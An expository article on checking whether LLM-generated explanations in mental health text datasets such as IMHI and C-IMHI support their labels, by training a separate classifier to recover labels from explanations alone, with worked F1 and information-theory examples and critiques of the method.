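# Using a separate classifier to check whether LLM-generated explanations support their labels in mental health text analysis

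## Mental health labels, generated explanations and the question of support

Mental health text analysis uses computer programs to find signs of depression, stress, suicide risk and similar conditions in what people write, most often on social media. For years, the standard program labeled a post without explaining why. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, can return a label with a few sentences of explanation. The explanation helps anyone deciding whether to act on the label, but only if it supports that label. Some researchers have tested this by training a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the explanation alone.

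### One post and the labels it can carry

Take an invented post of a kind common on Reddit, the discussion site that supplies much of the field's data:

> Rent is due Friday and my manager cut my shifts again. I've been up since three doing sums in my head. My sister keeps telling me it'll work out and I just nod so she stops worrying.

Someone asks an LLM whether the writer of a post suffers from stress. The LLM answers "Yes" and explains: "The poster has lost hours at work, does not know how to pay the rent and lies awake over it. These are signs of stress." In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT generate about 105,000 explanations in roughly this format for IMHI, their English dataset of posts, labels and explanations.

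Stress detection is a yes/no task, as are the depression and loneliness tasks in the same dataset. Other tasks require one choice from a list. SWMH, a set of Reddit posts, has the labels suicide, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and none. A sensible labeller might hesitate between anxiety and none for the invented post. SAD, a set of short messages, has nine labels for causes of stress, including school, family, work and finance. The post is hard to label here because the rent suggests finance and the lost shifts suggest work, but only one label is allowed.

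A post can also carry several labels at once. MultiWD covers six dimensions of wellness (spiritual, physical, intellectual, social, vocational and emotional), and the invented post touches at least the vocational and the physical. Yang and colleagues turned each dimension into a separate yes/no question, so 2,624 training posts became 15,744 examples. *MentalGLM Series* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a Chinese counterpart, C-IMHI, which keeps a post's labels together. In one of its tasks, a post can show any of twelve cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as all-or-nothing thinking.

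What an explanation must show depends on the task. An explanation for the label "Yes" in stress detection needs only to identify some stress, but one for "finance" as the cause should also give a reason to choose finance over work. "The poster has fewer shifts and the rent is due" doesn't give such a reason.

### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from people who read the posts. For *Dreaddit*, Turcan and McKeown (2019) split Reddit posts into five-sentence segments and asked at least five crowd workers per segment whether the author was expressing stress and felt negatively about it, not whether the situation sounded stressful. The majority vote became the label. All the workers agreed on only 39% of the segments, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A segment about a sick dog, a large vet's bill and a coming eviction was labelled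 "stress" by three votes to two, but the label doesn't show how close the vote was.

Other labels come from weak supervision, in which a simple rule assigns the label instead of a human reader. In *Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2020) collected the 54,412 posts of SWMH from five Reddit forums and labelled each post by its forum. If the invented post had appeared in the depression forum, its label would be "depression". A post there by the sister about her worries for the writer would get the same label, and Ji and colleagues note that people in these forums discuss their relatives' disorders as well as their own. One of the five forums, r/offmychest, is for confessions of any kind, and its posts presumably became the "none" class, even if some of them were desperate.

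The same team's Twitter dataset draws its depression and PTSD (post-traumatic stress disorder) tweets from an older collection that labels users, not individual tweets. So a tweet about how early one can take a pregnancy test got the label "PTSD". When Yang and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to explain that label, it replied that the label was wrong.

Clinicians can apply a stricter rule. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting mental health crises, the annotators label only the poster's own experiences, not remarks about friends or about self-harm in general. This difference affects any classifier trained on the labels. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes a comparison where classifiers trained on proxy signals did well on the same kind of data but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) added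 features for surface wording to a stress classifier built on features of writing style. The added features lowered the score on human-labelled posts by an average of 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1, but caused no such drop on automatically labelled posts. Hassan interprets this to mean that forum, keyword and self-report labels are tied to particular words, while human annotators respond more to how a person writes.

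This affects the explanations because Yang and colleagues put the dataset's label into ChatGPT's prompt, and Zhai and colleagues did the same with GPT-4. The resulting explanations are label-conditioned, meaning that the model was given the label and then generated reasons for it. Given the invented post and the label "depression", ChatGPT could well write that sleeplessness, worry and distance from a sister are typical of depression. Those reasons give the label some support, but they would give it just as much if the post's writer were only short of money, not depressed. Yang and colleagues had experts review the cases in which ChatGPT objected to a label, but that review would miss any wrong label that ChatGPT explained without objecting.

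### Classifiers and the F1 score

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers in this field start from BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. To fine-tune BERT for a task, researchers add a small layer that turns the network's numerical summary of a text into a label, then adjust both the layer and the network on labelled examples. In *MentalBERT*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted BERT to mental health text by continuing its word-prediction training on 13.7 million sentences from seven Reddit forums about mental health. Those seven include all five SWMH forums, so the resulting model, MentalBERT, already has a good deal of exposure to how people write in them before it is fine-tuned.

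A post-only classifier learns to predict the label from the post alone, while an explanation-only classifier learns to predict it from the generated explanation alone.

Researchers divide their examples into three sets before training. The classifier learns from the training set, and researchers use the validation set to choose among versions of it. They hold back the test set until the end, because a network with 110 million adjustable numbers can memorise examples instead of learning general patterns. Turcan and McKeown kept all the segments of each post on the same side of the split, so that no post was used for both training and testing.

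The usual score on the test set is F1. Accuracy, the share of right answers, flatters a classifier when one class is much larger than the other: if 90 posts in 100 show no distress, a program that always answers "no distress" is 90% accurate. F1 combines precision (of the posts the classifier flagged, how many belonged to the class?) with recall (of the posts in the class, how many did the classifier flag?). With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

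F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) used an LLM to identify posts in which people disclosed their own distress, then had two human annotators review 250 posts. The annotators found distress in 43 posts and none in 207. The LLM flagged 42 of the 43, but also 110 of the 207. Its F1 for the distress class is therefore 84 / (84 + 110 + 1), or 0.43. For the other class, it labeled 97 posts correctly, wrongly included 1 and missed 110, so its F1 is 194 / (194 + 1 + 110), or 0.64.

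Weighted F1 averages these class scores in proportion to the size of each class: (43 × 0.43 + 207 × 0.64) / 250, or 0.60. Because the larger class dominates the average, 0.60 hides the distress class's low score of 0.43. Papers often multiply weighted F1 by 100. On that scale, Yang and colleagues list post-only MentalBERT classifiers at 80.0 for Dreaddit and 71.1 for SWMH.

A high score means agreement with whatever produced the labels. Chhetri and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, where the score of a classifier trained on the LLM's labels measures consistency with the LLM, not the ability to diagnose.

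### Four questions about an explanation

An explanation supports its label when its reasons count in favour of that label. For example, lost income, unpaid rent and a sleepless night count in favour of "Yes" for stress. The explanation "The poster has a job and a sister" could be accurate but would not support any stress label.

An explanation can support its label without being true. "The poster has stopped eating and cries at work every day" would support "Yes" better than the original explanation does, but it is entirely made up. Subtler errors come from reading too much into the post. For example, an explanation for the label "No" might say, "The poster feels reassured by a caring sister". The post shows that the sister offered reassurance, but the nodding suggests that it did not work. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs the private Instagram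 messages of 80 adolescents and had the models predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires. The models frequently made this same mistake, taking supportive messages as evidence that a teenager felt supported even when the teenager had reported otherwise.

Whether an explanation supports its label is separate from whether it is faithful or plausible. These standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If an LLM answered "Yes" to every post containing the word "rent", its explanation about lost shifts and lying awake would support the label, fit the post and satisfy most readers. It would still be unfaithful, because the shifts and the sleep played no part in the answer. The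 explanation "Yes, because the post contains the word 'rent'" would be faithful but implausible.

Careful reading cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning or merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful reason, and takes that reason to be the model's own. Researchers have to test for faithfulness indirectly, for instance by changing the word "rent" and seeing whether the answer changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Label-conditioned explanations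 are also harder to interpret because the prompt supplies the label, so the model may have made no decision for the explanation to reflect.

Published rating schemes sometimes mix these questions. Yang and colleagues asked human raters to score "consistency" from 0 to 3. To get the top score, an explanation must agree with its label and also be fluent and free of errors, so the score combines support for the label with writing quality. A separate "reliability" score measures whether the explanation is true to the post, with 0 for invented symptoms. "Professionality" measures whether the explanation identifies the symptoms that a psychologist would consider important.

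### The check and the reason for automating it

Researchers train a classifier on some of the generated explanations to predict their labels from the explanations alone. They then measure its accuracy or F1 on explanations it has not seen. This measurement is the recovery score, and researchers take a high score as evidence that the explanations support their labels.

Yang et al. and Zhai et al. both call this property "consistency", which is also their term for their human ratings. The check addresses one of the four questions, support. The classifier never receives the post, so its score cannot show whether a symptom mentioned in the explanation was made up.

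An automatic check is appealing mostly because there are so many explanations. Yang and colleagues used them to train MentaLLaMA, a family of models that produce both labels and explanations, so a systematic fault in the explanations can pass into the models. Yet human raters scored only 200 of the roughly 105,000 explanations, about one in 500. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology scored each of the 200. At one minute per reading, three readings of every explanation would take 5,250 hours, more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

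## The case for the check: a supported label can be recovered from its explanation

Researchers who use the check expect that if the explanations in a dataset reliably support their labels, explanations for "Yes" will give different reasons from explanations for "No", and a classifier trained on enough pairs will learn to tell them apart. If many explanations support some other label, the training pairs will contradict each other and the classifier will do badly. Yang and colleagues reason that more consistent pairs should produce a more precise classifier. Zhai and colleagues take a strong score to indicate consistent patterns between explanations and labels, and the absence of a significant gap on the test set to confirm that the patterns extend to new explanations.

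Some arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose 10 explanations in every 100 argue for the wrong label. One of them might list lost shifts, unpaid rent and a sleepless night, yet carry the label "No" for stress. A classifier that always names the label an explanation argues for would answer "Yes", and the scoring would count an error. Its accuracy would be 90%. If m is the share of mismatched explanations and a is the accuracy of this ideal classifier, then

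m = 1 − a.

A real classifier also makes its own mistakes, mostly on explanations that have nothing wrong with them. So m will normally be smaller than 1 − a, and an accuracy of 95% would mean that at most about 5 in 100 explanations are mismatched.

This all assumes that the classifier answers with the label that the reasons support. Earlier work on a different task gives some reason to expect this, and some reason to be careful about assuming it.

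### Earlier work on pairs of sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid more than 6,000 crowd workers to explain the labels in a large existing collection of such pairs. In one pair labelled "contradiction", the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick requires using hands. The workers knew the label before they wrote, so their explanations are a human counterpart of the label-conditioned explanations in IMHI.

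Camburu and colleagues wanted a system that first writes an explanation and then chooses the label from the explanation alone. Their goal was not to audit explanations, but such a system can work only if explanations identify their labels. To test this, they trained a network on the human explanations without the sentences. It predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set, while a similar network that received both sentences and no explanation averaged 84.01%. The explanations were presumably more predictive because their writers already knew the labels.

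They add that a supported label cannot always be recovered from its explanation. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". The explanation alone doesn't show which label it belongs to, although a longer explanation of the contradiction could. Similarly, in mental health text, "The poster has fewer shifts and the rent is due" fits both "work" and "finance". A low recovery score can therefore come from explanations that support their labels but also fit other labels.

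High scores also need careful interpretation. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the human explanations by hand, giving partial credit to incomplete ones, and put the error rate at 9.62%. For entailment it was 19.55%, in part because many workers gave only some of the argument. Evidently, part of an argument is often enough to identify a label. The gap between label accuracy and explanation quality was wider for explanations that a network had generated. Their best explain-first system chose the right label for 81.71% of the test pairs, but when they graded its explanations for the first 100 pairs, those that led to a right label earned only 64.27% of the available credit.

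Kumar and Talukdar (2020) offer a reason for this in *NILE*. Explanations in the collection tend to follow a pattern for each label, such as "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral and "X implies Y" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues had already found and replaced the least informative of these explanations, about 11% of the collection, but the patterns remained. A classifier can therefore predict the label from the wording without assessing the argument.

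Kumar and Talukdar's system removes that shortcut. It has three generators, each of which writes an explanation for one label, whether or not that label is correct. Given a premise about two men in a bicycle race and a hypothesis about people catching fish, the entailment generator wrote that "catching fish is a form of competition". The contradiction generator wrote that competing and catching are different actions, and the neutral generator wrote that racing does not imply fishing. In one version of the system, a classifier then chose the label from these three explanations alone. Because every pair came with one explanation of each form, the classifier could not rely on recognising the forms and had to find the sound argument. It was right for 84% to 88% of the test pairs, depending on how it combined the three explanations. That is well below the earlier 96.83%, but the comparison is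 loose because a model wrote these explanations and people wrote the earlier ones.

In another version, the classifier also received the two sentences. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one from another pair with the same label. Accuracy fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%, so the classifier had made little use of the explanations' content. They then retrained it with swapped explanations as examples to reject. The same test now reduced accuracy to between 31.6% and 35.3%, about the level of guessing among three labels. They used five human judges to assess whether the explanations were correct. The best version that used explanations alone labelled 85 of 100 test pairs correctly, and the judges accepted on average 78 of those 85 explanations.

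### The check on IMHI

Yang and colleagues used label recovery as a quality check. They began with ten existing datasets of labeled posts. For each dataset, experts wrote one instruction and 35 explanations, for a total of 350 explanations. All of them follow one template, with the label first, then the word "Reasoning:", then the explanation itself.

Each prompt to ChatGPT contained the instruction, two expert-written examples for each possible label (eighteen for SAD, which has nine labels), the new post and its label. The prompt ended with the label and the word "Reasoning:", so ChatGPT had only the explanation to write. If the invented post about the rent were labelled "work", the prompt would end with "Work. Reasoning:", and ChatGPT might continue, "The poster's manager has cut their shifts."

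The template makes it easy to separate the two parts again. Yang and colleagues split each response at "Reasoning:", then gave the explanation to MentalBERT as input and used the label as the answer to learn:

[label]ᵢᵖ = MentalBERT([explanation]ᵢ)

Here i is the number of the pair, and p marks the label as predicted. Each dataset has its own classifier, which is trained on the explanations for the original training posts and tested on the explanations for the original test posts.

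The datasets differ greatly in size and difficulty. The last column below gives the weighted F1 of a post-only MentalBERT classifier, from Yang and colleagues' comparison of models.

| Dataset | What the label records | Training explanations | Test explanations | Post-only F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | depression, yes or no | 1,003 | 405 | 94.6 |
| CLP | depression, yes or no | 456 | 299 | 62.6 |
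| Dreaddit | stress, yes or no | 2,837 | 414 | 80.0 |
| Loneliness | loneliness, yes or no | 2,463 | 531 | 83.0 |
| SWMH | one of four conditions, or none | 34,822 | 10,882 | 71.1 |
| T-SID | one of three conditions, or none | 3,071 | 959 | 88.6 |
| SAD | one of nine causes of stress | 5,547 | 684 | 67.3 |
| CAMS | one of five causes of depression or suicidality, or none | 2,207 | 625 | 39.7 |
| MultiWD | six wellness dimensions, yes or no for each | 15,744 | 2,441 | 76.2 |
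| IRF | two interpersonal risks, yes or no for each | 3,943 | 2,113 | 76.7 |

All ten explanation-only classifiers scored above 93.5 on their test explanations. On nine of the ten datasets, MentalBERT recovered the label better from ChatGPT's explanation than from the post. The difference is largest for CAMS, where the score rises from 39.7 to more than 93.5. One could argue that the explanations pick out what matters in a post and drop the rest. But ChatGPT also had the label in its prompt, which the post-only classifier did not, so we should expect a large difference whether or not the reasons are good.

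The second test uses explanations written by experts. A classifier that does well on ChatGPT's explanations only because it has picked up ChatGPT's habits should do worse on explanations by people. Scores stayed above 94% on nine of the ten datasets and reached 100% on four of those. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations are highly consistent with their labels, and they then use the same classifiers to score models' answers.

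The expert-written set is a weaker test than those figures suggest. It has only 35 explanations per dataset, so one error lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. A classifier that is right 92% of the time would get all 35 right about once in 19 attempts (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.054). The set is also not independent of the training data, because ChatGPT's prompts included some of these same explanations as examples.

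The exception is SAD, at 86.6%, which corresponds to four or five errors in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of its labels are too close in meaning, such as "school" and "work", or "family" and "social relation". This is plausible, and Camburu and colleagues had described the same problem, that a sound explanation may not single out its label. But the SAD classifier scored above 93.5 on the test explanations, where the labels are just as close. ChatGPT's explanations may indicate their labels more explicitly than the experts' do. With so few expert explanations, the difference could also be partly chance.

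### When ChatGPT rejected the label

ChatGPT sometimes disagreed with the label in its prompt. In one MultiWD post, someone felt warm inside when a cashier smiled, and is now home alone and wants a girlfriend. The post is labeled "Yes" for the spiritual dimension, but ChatGPT answered no, saying the post mentions no search for meaning or purpose. A CAMS post about a drunken evening with friends is labeled "relationship", which ChatGPT changed to "medication". In a post from the loneliness dataset, someone sulks because every ramen shop is closed on New Year's Day. ChatGPT answered "Yes", but the original label, "No", looks better.

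Yang and colleagues count a label as correct when ChatGPT and the dataset agree on it. Agreement was above 90% for seven of the ten datasets. It was below 80% for loneliness and IRF, which they attribute to the subjectivity of those tasks, and below 70% for T-SID, which they attribute to its weakly supervised labels. If these rates hold across all the splits, these three datasets alone produced more than 3,500 disputed cases. Experts checked the disputed cases and rewrote the label, the explanation or both.

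The rewriting affects what the recovery score means, because the check should catch responses that carry the label "Yes" but whose explanation supports "No". If the experts repaired these responses before the classifiers were trained, the scores describe a cleaned dataset without the most obvious mismatches. If not, the scores describe ChatGPT's raw output. Yang and colleagues do not state whether the repairs or the training came first. The T-SID result hints that the repairs did, because a score above 93.5 would be hard to reach if nearly a third of the explanations contradicted their labels, unless those explanations had regular wording of their own that the classifier could learn.

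### The check on Chinese posts

Zhai and colleagues repeated the procedure for C-IMHI, with GPT-4 in place of ChatGPT. Their three source datasets come mainly from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. SOS-HL-1K contains 1,249 posts labelled as high or low suicide risk. SocialCD-3K contains 3,407 posts labelled with whichever of twelve cognitive distortions apply. CP contains 4,595 single sentences labelled with elements of the thought patterns that cognitive behavioural therapy describes, in four broad classes and nineteen narrower ones. Experts wrote 78 explanations, following written guidance on what to look for. For suicide risk, the guidance listed signs of intent, such as hopelessness, and signs of a plan, such as a method or a date.

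GPT-4's prompts included the label, expert explanations, and relevant background knowledge from an outside source. GPT-4 agreed with 95% of the labels in SOS-HL-1K and 99% in the other two datasets. A keyword search found the disagreements, and experts corrected them.

The classifier was Chinese MentalBERT, a Chinese model adapted to mental health text in much the same way as MentalBERT. Zhai and colleagues kept each dataset's training, validation and test sets but replaced each post with its explanation. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 16, with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00002 and cross-entropy loss, which penalises the classifier more heavily the less probability it gives to the correct label. They then ran the version that did best on the validation set on the test explanations and the expert-written ones.

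| Dataset | Post-only F1 | Test explanations | Recovery score, test | Expert explanations | Recovery score, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS-HL-1K | 81.30 | 250 | 100.00 | 22 | 95.65 |
| SocialCD-3K | 74.91 | 682 | 99.56 | 28 | 92.53 |
| CP | 79.22 (broad), 47.58 (narrow) | 945 | 98.47 | 28 | 100.00 |

The scores for the expert-written explanations depend on very few errors. Half of the 22 SOS-HL-1K explanations are for high risk. Zhai and colleagues report that the classifier found all of these with a precision of 91.66%, which fits 11 true positives and one false positive, a low-risk explanation classified as high risk. F1 is therefore 22 / (22 + 1 + 0), or 95.65%. In SocialCD-3K, an explanation can have several labels, and the score pools the counts across labels. The reported precision and recall fit 31 correct labels, two that the classifier wrongly added and three that it missed.

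Overall, the scores are even higher than for IMHI. The result for SOS-HL-1K stands out because the same type of network scored 81.30 on the posts but made no errors on 250 explanations. If the disputed 5% of explanations had still been in the test set, there would have been about a dozen, so here too they were probably corrected before the test.

Zhai and colleagues are more careful than Yang and colleagues about what this establishes. They call the check only a way to estimate consistency, by assessing whether the classifier can "identify stable patterns within the dataset". Good reasons produce such patterns, but so do the habits of form in the inference explanations. Zhai and colleagues still take the scores as a sign of high consistency, and they point out that human raters also scored the explanations highly on consistency.

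### Uses outside mental health

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) applies a similar test in misinformation research, comparing two automatic fact-checkers. One produces its verdict and explanation together, while the other uses a separate model for each. A "judge" classifier predicts a verdict from each explanation, and the score is how often this prediction matches the fact-checker's own verdict. The judge's predictions matched more often for the joint system. *In Crowd Veritas* treats this as evidence, though not definitive proof, that joint prediction improves consistency.

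The judge in that experiment was trained on reference explanations from an existing dataset, so neither fact-checker influenced it. Yang and colleagues' classifiers were trained on the same ChatGPT output they were meant to assess. If ChatGPT regularly gave the wrong kind of reason for some label, their classifiers could learn to link that reason to the label and still score well. A judge with separate training data would be more likely to disagree. The expert-written set gives some of the same protection, but only during testing.

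*READER* (2026) presents a small language model that classifies a text as human-written or AI-written and generates an explanation. The model's verdicts are right about 95% of the time, and *READER* reports that the explanations generally support them. But an explanation can support a wrong verdict just as well as a right one. For a short human-written story about a holiday in Florida, the model's explanation cited the very simple sentences as a sign of casual human writing. GPT-5.2 wrongly classified the story as AI-written, and its explanation cited the same sentences as a sign of AI.

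Other researchers ask an LLM to judge whether an explanation matches its label. In *SMARTER* (2025), which concerns toxic language, GPT-4o-mini decides whether an explanation entails its label, contradicts it or is neutral. It chose "entail" more than 96% of the time. One of the researchers independently labelled 150 cases and agreed with it almost completely (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). *CLSGen* (2026) uses an LLM judge on clinical text and finds explanation and label consistent in over 99.8% of the usable outputs for one dataset and about 95% for another. An LLM judge needs no training set and assesses support directly, whereas a classifier only predicts a label, from which support must be inferred. However, somebody has to check the judge, as *SMARTER* does with its 150 cases. *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025) still uses human raters, with two clinical psychology experts scoring explanations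 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

### What the check does well

The check needs little compute and no new annotation. MentalBERT is much smaller than the models that write the explanations, and Zhai and colleagues trained their classifiers on a single gaming graphics card. The labels are already in the dataset, and the expert-written explanations were already needed for the prompts.

The check also covers far more explanations than people can read. The ten IMHI test sets alone contain over 19,000. It does not assess the training explanations individually, because the classifier has already learned from them. A researcher could check these too by splitting the data into five parts, training a classifier on four and predicting the labels of the fifth, then repeating this with a new classifier until each part has been held out once. Every explanation would then have a prediction from a classifier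 that had not trained on it.

A classifier's predictions for individual explanations can expose pairs whose label and explanation don't match. The smiling cashier post is labeled "Yes", but its explanation argues that the post has nothing spiritual in it. A classifier trained mostly on sound pairs should predict "No", and a human reader could then review the conflict. A score of 93.5 on SWMH's 10,882 test explanations corresponds to roughly 700 errors, which one person could read in about 12 hours at a minute each. Some would be real mismatches, and others would be sound explanations that the classifier got wrong. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report reviewing their classifiers' errors this way, so the proportion of each is unknown.

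## Does the classifier detect support, or any regular pattern?

An explanation-only classifier can score highly without detecting whether explanations support their labels. It is trained to predict each label from its explanation, whether or not the reasons given favour that label. If the training data pair good reasons for "No" with the label "Yes", the classifier is trained to answer "Yes". The recovery score therefore measures how predictable the labels are from the explanations, and researchers need a further argument to show that the explanations support the labels.

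### A dataset with every label reversed

If all the labels were swapped on 1,000 sound explanations from a stress dataset, half labelled "Yes" and half "No", none of the explanations would support its new label. For example, "The poster has lost hours at work and lies awake over the rent" would be labelled "No", and "The poster describes a quiet weekend and has no complaints" would be labelled "Yes". A classifier trained on these pairs would still learn that lost work and sleepless nights go with "No". If the same network scored 100% before the swap, it should score 100% after it, because only the names of the classes have changed.

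The classifier could recover a label even if the explanations for it contained no reasons. For example, if every explanation for "No" were blank and no others were, the classifier could identify that label perfectly.

Information theory makes the point exact. Let L be the label and E the explanation. The mutual information between them is

I(L; E) = H(L) − H(L | E),

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the explanation, and H(L | E) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, H(L) is 1 bit. If the explanation settles the label, H(L | E) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Swapping the labels leaves both terms unchanged, because it only renames the outcomes. Support depends on something else. If A is the label that the reasons in E favour, the share of supported labels is P(L = A), which is 1 before the swap and 0 after it.

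A high recovery score does guarantee high mutual information. When a classifier for a two-class task errs on a share e of the explanations, a result called Fano's inequality gives

I(L; E) ≥ H(L) − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If a classifier predicts two equally common labels from the explanations with 5% error, the explanations carry at least 0.71 of the possible 1 bit of information about the label. Scores as high as those on IMHI and C-IMHI are therefore strong evidence that the explanations are informative about their labels.

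Nobody has reason to suspect that ChatGPT reversed all its labels, but the score alone could not reveal such a reversal, or a smaller one limited to a certain kind of post.

### Random and systematic mismatches

Suppose the labels of 50 randomly chosen explanations, 5% of the 1,000 sound ones, are shuffled among themselves. About half will get their original label back, leaving about 25 mismatched pairs. These mismatches follow no pattern that a classifier could learn, so it still predicts the label that the reasons favour. Its accuracy falls from 100% to about 97.5%, and the mutual information from 1 bit to about 0.83. With nine equally common labels, only about one in nine of the shuffled explanations would get its original label back, and accuracy would fall to about 95.6%.

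Now suppose that 50 mismatched explanations share a feature. For example, when a post labelled "Yes" mentions a kind relative, ChatGPT tends to write only that the poster "feels reassured by a caring sister", which is a reason to answer "No". If explanations of this kind nearly always carry the label "Yes", the classifier will learn to answer "Yes" to them, and its accuracy will stay close to 100%. This dataset has twice as many mismatches as the shuffled one but a higher score.

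The earlier estimate, that 95% accuracy means at most about 5% of explanations are mismatched, therefore holds only if the mismatches have no pattern and are the minority. If a random share m of the labels in a two-class task is reversed, the best possible accuracy is the larger of m and 1 − m, so a score of 95% is consistent with either 5% or 95% mismatches.

Language models' mistakes often follow a pattern. *SMARTER*, the work on toxic language, describes explanations that contradicted their labels. On one dataset, the contradictory explanations from a Llama model tended to describe negative or offensive sentiments in the post and then end with the label "Normal". Those from a T5 model generally asserted a label at the start and rejected it at the end. A classifier trained on enough examples could learn either pattern.

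ChatGPT's objections to its assigned labels could have the same effect. Such objections also occur outside mental health. In *InstructAV*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT that two texts had the same author and asked it to explain why, and it sometimes replied, "The correct answer is no." If ChatGPT's objections in IMHI, such as "the assigned label is wrong" for the pregnancy-test tweet, fell mostly on the label "PTSD", any classifier trained on the raw responses would learn to treat those words as a sign of "PTSD". Responses that openly refused to support the label would then raise the recovery score.

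Changing the reasons and checking how the classifier's output changes can show what it responds to. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, propose three requirements for any measure of consistency between explanations and labels. It should give its highest scores to reference explanations constructed to be consistent, react appropriately when someone alters an explanation's meaning, and not depend on how well the explaining model performs its task. None of the existing measures they tested on three text classification datasets met all three requirements. They attribute this to the measures' pretraining, which they say distorts the scores.

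The second requirement suggests a simple test of the recovery score, in which "cannot pay the rent" becomes "has paid the rent", "lies awake" becomes "sleeps well", and the rest of the wording stays the same. A classifier that responds to the reasons should change its answer, while one that relies on phrasing may not. The test wouldn't expose a classifier trained on swapped labels, because it would also change its answer, but in the wrong direction. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report a test like this.

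### The expert-written explanations as an anchor

Defenders of the check can reply that a classifier trained on the reversed dataset would score about 0% on explanations written by experts, because the experts' reasons support the labels they are attached to. Yang and colleagues found scores above 94% on nine of their ten expert-written sets, so their classifiers did not learn a wholesale reversal. The ten sets contain 350 explanations in total, and the reported scores imply at least about 335 correct answers. This is enough to show that the classifiers mostly connect reasons and labels the way people do.

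It isn't enough to show this for each dataset. The table gives 95% intervals by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Each interval is the range of underlying accuracies that fit the result reasonably well.

| Expert-written set | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An IMHI set with a score of 100% | 35 of 35 | 90% to 100% |
| An IMHI set just above 94% | 33 of 35 | 81% to 98% |
| SAD, at 86.6% | about 30 of 35 | 71% to 94% |
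| SOS-HL-1K, Chinese suicide risk | 21 of 22 | 78% to 99% |

The ranges for SAD and for a set just above 94% overlap by more than ten percentage points, so the gap between them needs no special explanation. The 95.65% for Chinese suicide risk would have been 100% without the single error in that set.

Small sets can also easily miss a pattern that affects few explanations. If 5% of ChatGPT's explanations had the fault with the caring sister, and the experts wrote about such posts equally often, there is about a 17% chance that 35 expert explanations would include no such posts (0.95³⁵). For 22 explanations, the chance is about 32%. The chances may be higher for the Chinese data, because Zhai and colleagues asked their experts to explain representative posts, and odd explanations are probably more common for unusual posts.

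More expert explanations would narrow the intervals, but the test would not be independent while some of them also serve as prompt examples. Yang and colleagues' description suggests that they chose the examples once per dataset. If so, the prompts used 4 of the 35 explanations for a yes/no task, 10 for SWMH and 18 for SAD. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's imitations of these examples should do well on the originals, whether it has learned the reasons or only the phrases that ChatGPT copied.

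It is hard to say how much this overlap matters. SAD had the largest share of its expert set in the prompts and still got the lowest score, so overlap doesn't guarantee a high score. An easy first step would be to drop the prompt examples from the test, though the remaining explanations come from the same experts and template. A stronger test would use at least a few hundred explanations per dataset, written by clinicians who had seen neither the prompts nor the template. At 95% accuracy, 300 explanations would give a confidence interval of about 92% to 97%.

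The human ratings protect better against systematic mismatches, because raters see the label and can give a score of 0 when the explanation doesn't fit it. A fault in 5% of the dataset would appear in about ten of the 200 explanations that Yang and colleagues had rated. But most explanations could still score above 2.5 for consistency, as reported, if ten scored 0. The mean of 2.53 that Zhai and colleagues report for 100 explanations is also compatible with as many as 15 zeros, if all the others scored close to 3. A count of the zeros would be more useful here than an average. The 200 IMHI explanations also cover ten datasets, about 20 each, so a fault specific to one dataset could easily go unnoticed.

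### Low scores and faulty explanations

A low recovery score could also have several causes. Many explanations may fail to support their labels, or the labels may be too close in meaning, as with "school" and "work" in SAD. The classifier may have had too few training examples, since CLP has 456 training explanations and SOS-HL-1K has 749. A small network may also misclassify an explanation whose argument is clear to a reader.

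Chance in training adds to this. Fine-tuning starts from partly random settings, and with little data, different starting points can produce quite different classifiers. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained one model three times to detect 24 risk and protective factors in 1,635 posts about suicide, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point. The F1 scores were 0.596, 0.613 and 0.518. Some factors appear in as few as eight posts, and each factor counts equally in the average, so a two-class task would probably vary less. Still, a gap of a few points between two recovery scores means little without repeated runs, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report any.

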